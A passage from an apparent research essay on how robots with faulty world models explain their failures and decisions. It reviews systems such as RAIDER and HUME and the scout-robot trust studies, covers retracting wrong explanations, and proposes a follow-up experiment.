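They tested RAIDER on 260 cases in a simulated household. It gave the correct explanation 88.8% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the same language model when it received a description of the whole scene instead of tools. It did worst on obstructed objects (75%) and on objects with unsuitable properties, such as ones that don't open (68.4%). In 47.4% of its failures it had never made the necessary check, and in another 26.3% it had all the information but drew the wrong conclusion. A missed check resembles a missing hypothesis in the Bayesian test, because the system settles on an answer without having considered the true one. (RAIDER used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might miss fewer.)

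The tools drew their answers from the simulator's records, so the results mainly measure how well the language model queried the tools and reasoned. When a vision model supplied the answers from images instead, the system correctly explained fewer than half the cases in five of the eight categories.

Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues also had a language model turn RAIDER's correct explanations into recovery plans, which could include asking a person for help. The plans were valid in 85.1% of cases when the model received only the explanation, 69.0% when it also received a description of the scene, and 36.8% when it received only the description. The test excluded cases that RAIDER explained wrongly, so it doesn't show how often a wrong explanation leads to a harmful recovery.

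*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system in which a robot tests hypotheses as part of its plan. When the robot's model of its environment lacks something the task requires, a language model generates a hypothesis that an object exists somewhere, that it has a certain property, or that an action has a certain effect. Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it, such as holding the object in front of the camera. Actions that rely on an unchecked hypothesis carry ten times the penalty of other actions, so the planner tends to schedule the check first.

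In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing what the "increase" button did. It guessed that each press would add 10 seconds, pressed once, saw the display rise by 5, and revised its model. In another, it had to turn off the living room light. It pressed one of two switches, went to the living room, found the light still on, and concluded that the other switch controlled it. In both cases the robot treated a single observation as conclusive. That works for a light switch, but a button that adds more time per press after the first minute would mislead it.

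In a simulated task with blocks, HUME replanned about 38.5% less often than methods that relied on a language model alone. Planners that treated the hypotheses as uncertain also succeeded more often than those that treated them as facts. On the physical robot, Xiao and colleagues repeated failed movements until they succeeded, to keep execution errors out of the results. This is a reasonable way to test planning, but it removes the chance failures that a robot would normally have to distinguish from errors in its model.

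Most of HUME's failures came from its checks. For instance, the robot could pick up a fish burger and classify it as chicken because its grip hid the label. HUME records each hypothesis only as true, false or unknown. If half the burgers are chicken and the check is right 90% of the time, one in ten of the burgers that pass is fish, yet the robot would tell its owner it had verified that the burger was chicken. A true hypothesis that a check wrongly rejects may also stay rejected, because the system keeps a list of rejected hypotheses to avoid proposing them again.

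The planner is also optimistic. It treats each outcome as a separate action, as the later version of FF-Replan does, and then deletes the outcomes in which a check fails. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is unsuitable when risk matters. A robot might go through an unfamiliar door to test a hypothesis and find that it can't open the door from the other side. HUME also assumes that every task is achievable, so running out of attempts doesn't show that a task is impossible.

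### Withdrawing an explanation

The agent that uses DiscoverHistory drops earlier assumptions when later observations contradict them, and HUME replaces hypotheses that fail their checks. But the robot's owner may already have acted on the old explanation, and neither paper describes a way to tell the owner that it has changed.

Revising the model does not necessarily invalidate every earlier explanation. If the robot stores the facts that each explanation relied on, it can find the explanations that used the revised fact. But to recheck a claim such as "this was the best route", it has to plan again, because any part of the model might affect the comparison.

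| Earlier statement | What the robot has since learned | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Buying the glasses was impossible." | They cost $18, and it had $20 | Withdraw the statement |
| "It was impossible because the glasses cost $25." | They cost $18, but the till was out of order | Keep the conclusion and withdraw the reason |
| "My price list had the glasses at $25." | They cost $18 | Keep the statement and add that the list was wrong |
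| "The first grasp probably failed by chance." | Two more grasps failed | Withdraw the statement, though it was reasonable at the time |

In the last row, unlike the others, the robot has learned only that its statement is now improbable, not that it was false. If it had first said the cup had about a one in twelve chance of being stuck, it would only need to update that figure. A robot that gives a single cause with no probability will have to retract its explanations more often.

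A corrected explanation should identify the statement that was wrong, since an owner who hears only the new explanation may still believe parts of the old one. It should also give the evidence for the change and say whether the robot would have acted differently had it known. In the first case, the robot could say, "I told you I couldn't buy the glasses. My price list was out of date. They cost $18, so I could have bought them, and I would have if I had known."

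The robot must also not replace its original reason with a better one it discovered later. Suppose it left the shop because of the old price and then learned that the till was out of order. If its owner asks again why it left, an explainer that uses the revised model will cite the till. The till did make the purchase impossible, but it was not the robot's reason for leaving. To answer correctly, the robot must keep a copy of the model it used at the time. It can then use the old model to explain why it acted and the new one to judge whether the action was right.

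The robot may have to revise its explanation more than once. After three failed grasps, it tells its owner that the cup is probably stuck. If a fourth grasp succeeds, the probability that the cup was stuck falls from 88% back to 45%. The robot should then withdraw its claim, but it shouldn't confidently go back to blaming bad luck, because the two explanations are again almost equally likely.

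## What people do with explanations from a fallible robot

An explanation can help an owner notice an error in a robot's model, but it can also make the robot sound so reliable that the owner stops checking. To find out which happens, researchers need to measure how often people follow the robot's right and wrong recommendations. People will follow more of both if explanations only increase trust, but fewer of the wrong ones if explanations help them notice errors.

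### A scout with a broken camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, recruited 220 people online, each of whom searched the eight buildings of a simulated town with a robot. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant searching the whole town again. Each participant completed three such missions with the same type of robot.

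The robot had a detector for chemical and similar weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen, and a microphone. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while the others had one whose camera could not detect gunmen, so the robot sometimes called a dangerous building safe.

Both robots planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an extension of the MDP for agents that cannot observe the state directly, so they assign a probability to each possible state. Sentence templates turned parts of this model into messages. One group heard only the robot's assessment. A second group also heard the weapons detector and camera readings, and a third heard all of this plus the microphone reading. A fourth heard the assessment with a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

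Wang and colleagues added the last two messages after two readings made little difference in an initial round. They thought this was because a participant who suspects the camera still can't tell whether there are gunmen inside. The microphone can pick up a suspicious conversation where the camera detects nobody, and this conflict also lowers the robot's confidence. The results for the faulty robot were as follows:

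| Message | Trust (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Two readings | 4.28 | 4.46 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Three readings | 6.07 | 5.71 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 5.51 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The message with three readings and the message with the confidence level each did significantly better than the other two messages on every measure except how often people followed the robot, where no difference was significant. The explanations had no significant effect on any of these measures when the robot was always right.

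These averages also give a rough idea of which recommendations people followed. The faulty robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, according to Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper with overlapping data. A decision is correct if the participant either follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. If people followed a share r of the right recommendations and a share w of the wrong ones, then

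followed = 0.833r + 0.167w, correct = 0.833r + 0.167(1 − w).

These equations imply that people who heard only the assessment followed the robot 78% of the time when it was right (r) and 57% of the time when it was wrong (w). When the robot also gave its confidence level, r rose to 96% and w fell to 28%. These are estimates, because people who died searched the same buildings again, which changes the mix of decisions. The explanation therefore helped people notice errors and made them more willing to follow the robot when it was right.

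Wang and colleagues excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations, so the people who coped worst with the explanations may be missing from the results. The groups that saw the two successful messages were also recruited in a later round. But the gap in mission success is so large that neither problem is likely to account for all of it.

### What the trust ratings measured

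When the faulty robot stated its confidence, people rated their trust in it at 6.15, almost the same as for the perfect robot (6.18). The two groups also succeeded in nearly the same share of missions, so this trust may not have been misplaced.

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues looked more closely at 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how often people's own decisions were correct, but only at 0.28 with how often they followed the robot. Trust was highest among people who rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one. A high trust rating may therefore mean that people feel they know how to work with the robot, rather than that they think it is usually right. However, the analysis combines all four messages, so part of the correlation could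 arise because the better explanations improved both decisions and trust.

Explanations can also raise trust without helping people decide. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, who explained an unreliable aid to people before they used it. People trusted the aid more after the explanation, even though it only offered an excuse for the aid's errors and didn't help people spot them.

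### When the robot overrates its sensors

The robot calculated its confidence from its own model, so that confidence could be wrong if the model was wrong. Wang and colleagues mention that they could make the robot over- or underestimate the accuracy of its sensors, but none of their conditions isolates the effect. A later experiment shows how much the robot's stated confidence could differ from its actual accuracy.

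Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Is It My looks?*, had 61 students at a US military school complete eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission, and in half of the missions it also stated how confident it was. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, report that in one mission the robot stated 63% confidence for each of the three buildings it got wrong, and between 86% and 97% for the other twelve. If the 63% had been accurate, about two of those three assessments would have been right.

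The robot's figures were still good enough for deciding whether to wear the gear. In this version, putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds in total, and entering a dangerous building without it added three minutes. The gear is therefore worth wearing if the probability of danger is above 40/180, or 22%, that is, when the robot is less than 78% confident that a building is safe. Someone who took the robot's figures literally would have made the right choice at all 15 buildings.

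This worked because the robot had other evidence that conflicted with the camera's. Suppose instead that it has only the camera, and that one building in five contains gunmen. According to the robot's model, the camera misses gunmen 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. When the camera detects nobody, the robot calculates that the building is safe with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.99.

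If the camera is actually blind, it will detect nobody, and the robot will report 99% confidence that each building is safe, including those with gunmen. Only 80% of the buildings are safe, and because the reported confidence is always the same, no threshold can separate the robot's right assessments from its wrong ones. Its explanation will follow from its model and describe its calculation accurately, but give the listener no warning that the assessment could be wrong.

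Wang and colleagues planned to add the possibility of sensor failure to the robot's model, so that it would lose confidence in its camera after each miss. Their 2016 paper also includes a template for describing a sensor's reliability, as in "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." None of the four groups heard that statement, though someone who had already met gunmen three times without a warning could have challenged it.

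### Better decisions, worse diagnosis

The military students' results show what people gained and lost when they heard the robot's confidence.

| Measure | Assessment only | With confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0–1) | 0.41 | 0.28 |

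The students trusted the robot more but followed it less. With an error rate of 20%, the same calculation as before implies that they followed nearly all of the robot's wrong assessments when they heard only the assessments, and about a third when they also heard its confidence level.

Pynadath and colleagues compared the sequences of decisions in each mission. Participants made every decision correctly in 108 of the 248 missions in which the robot stated its confidence level, but in none of the 246 in which it did not. Without that information, most either followed the robot throughout or never wore the protective gear. Some of those who heard the confidence level set their threshold too high and ignored the robot whenever it was less than 90% confident, so they entered buildings without protection when it was 86% confident of danger.

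The last row of the table matters most for correcting a model. After each mission, participants named the parts of the robot that needed repair, and they did worse when they had heard the robot's confidence level. Wang and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the confidence level without thinking about where it came from, while the others had to work out what was wrong with the robot. Yet those who heard the confidence level felt they understood the robot better. An owner who relies on it in this way can work successfully with a faulty robot for months without getting it repaired.

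In half of the missions, the robot also admitted each mistake and promised to update its algorithms after the mission. This had no significant effect on any measure. But participants worked with a new robot in the next mission, so they never saw whether the first one kept its promise. The result therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to a robot that withdraws a false explanation and then behaves differently.

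### Robots that were right by construction

A rise in trust is harder to interpret in studies where the robot cannot be wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues tested the ShopWorld robot's answers on 89 people, each of whom read five short dialogues. One group read the system's normal answers, with follow-up questions about what the robot would otherwise have done. Another read brief replies such as "The alternative was impossible." A third read answers with the same content as the first group's, but with the robot's rules translated almost word for word from temporal logic.

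Participants rated their agreement that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, understood how it made decisions, and trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The normal answers scored significantly higher than the literal translations and the brief replies on both ratings of understanding. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the literal translations (p = 0.004), but their advantage over the brief replies was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The type of dialogue accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each rating of understanding and 12% in trust.

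These results support putting the answers into readable English. They don't show that the answers help people judge the robot, because the participants had no decision to make and no shop to inspect. Participants would have had no reason to give lower ratings if the robot's price list had been out of date. Kasenberg and colleagues later cautioned against treating the study as support for their explanation algorithm, since the versions they compared used the same algorithm and differed mainly in wording.

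Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation, in which a robot explains its plan by changing the listener's model. In one study, 22 people played a robot in a damaged building and explained its route by marking corrections on a teammate's old map. Most of those with no other instructions corrected every difference between that map and the robot's. When asked to use as little information as possible, most made only the corrections needed to show that the route was the best one, as the algorithm for minimal explanations does.

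In the other study, 27 people played the commander outside the building. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong judgment, and gave up 5 to hear an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged correctly, even when the explanation showed only that the route would work, so they weren't accepting every explained route as the best. Most also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

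However, the study scored commanders as if the robot's map were correct. If the robot had wrongly marked a clear corridor as blocked and taken a detour, a commander who accepted this correction would have earned 50 points for calling the detour the best route. The commanders also couldn't inspect the corridors themselves. Chakraborti and colleagues warned them of a 400-point penalty for approving a route that couldn't be carried out, which gave them a reason to be careful, but the study included no such routes. It shows that people can follow the reasoning from a corrected map to a route, but it didn't test whether they can spot a false correction.

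### Directions that survive a wrong turn

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) measured whether explanations improve what people do. These explanations tell the listener how to reach a goal, not why a planner chose an action. Fifty people saw complete maps of 24 small mazes and wrote 1,200 messages giving directions to a hidden treasure for a partner who could see only the area nearby.

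To rank the messages, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to turn each one into instructions for a simulated player. A message scored well if the player usually found the treasure, took a short path and rarely had to reinterpret the message. They selected a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Fifty people searched for the treasure without messages, and another 150 searched with them. Messages shortened the path by about eight steps on average, and each higher level of quality shortened it by almost four more. A separate group of 50 people rated the good messages most helpful and the bad ones least helpful.

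Messages that told people what to do led to shorter paths than messages that didn't (25 steps versus 34). But on difficult maps, people rated instructions alone as less helpful, while messages that also described the goal or a landmark kept their high ratings. Zhou and colleagues suggest that instructions such as "go up twice" stop working after one wrong turn, whereas a landmark lets people work out where they are and plan again.

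The writers always saw the correct map, so any wrong turns came from unclear directions or from the listener's mistakes. But the 24 maps form 12 pairs, and the two maps in each pair differ only in small details. Researchers could give people directions written for one map and have them search its twin, as if the writer's map were slightly out of date. Landmarks might help here too, because a listener can see that one is missing.

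### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines a planner whose model is wrong, a faithful explanation, and a listener who can check the explanation before acting. More broadly, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that still few studies have tested explanations in established human-agent tasks.

The scouting task would need only a few changes. The robot would have a blind camera that its model rates as 95% reliable, and no microphone to lower its confidence. For a cost of ten seconds, participants could look through a window before deciding whether to wear the gear. Different groups would hear:

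- only the assessment;
- the assessment and "I am 99% confident";
- the facts behind that figure: "My camera saw nobody, and it misses gunmen one time in twenty";
- a stock reassurance unrelated to the calculation.

The stock reassurance would show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to hearing one. Some participants would need a robot with a working camera, so that the researchers could tell justified doubt from general suspicion. The researchers would count how often each group looked through the window and how often it followed wrong advice. At the end, they would ask participants what the robot had got wrong, because the military students made better decisions but became worse at finding the fault.

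The task would also have to last long enough for people to become complacent. If one building in five has gunmen, the blind camera still gives the right answer at the other four, so participants who don't look through the window could enter several buildings unharmed and take each safe entry as evidence that the camera works.
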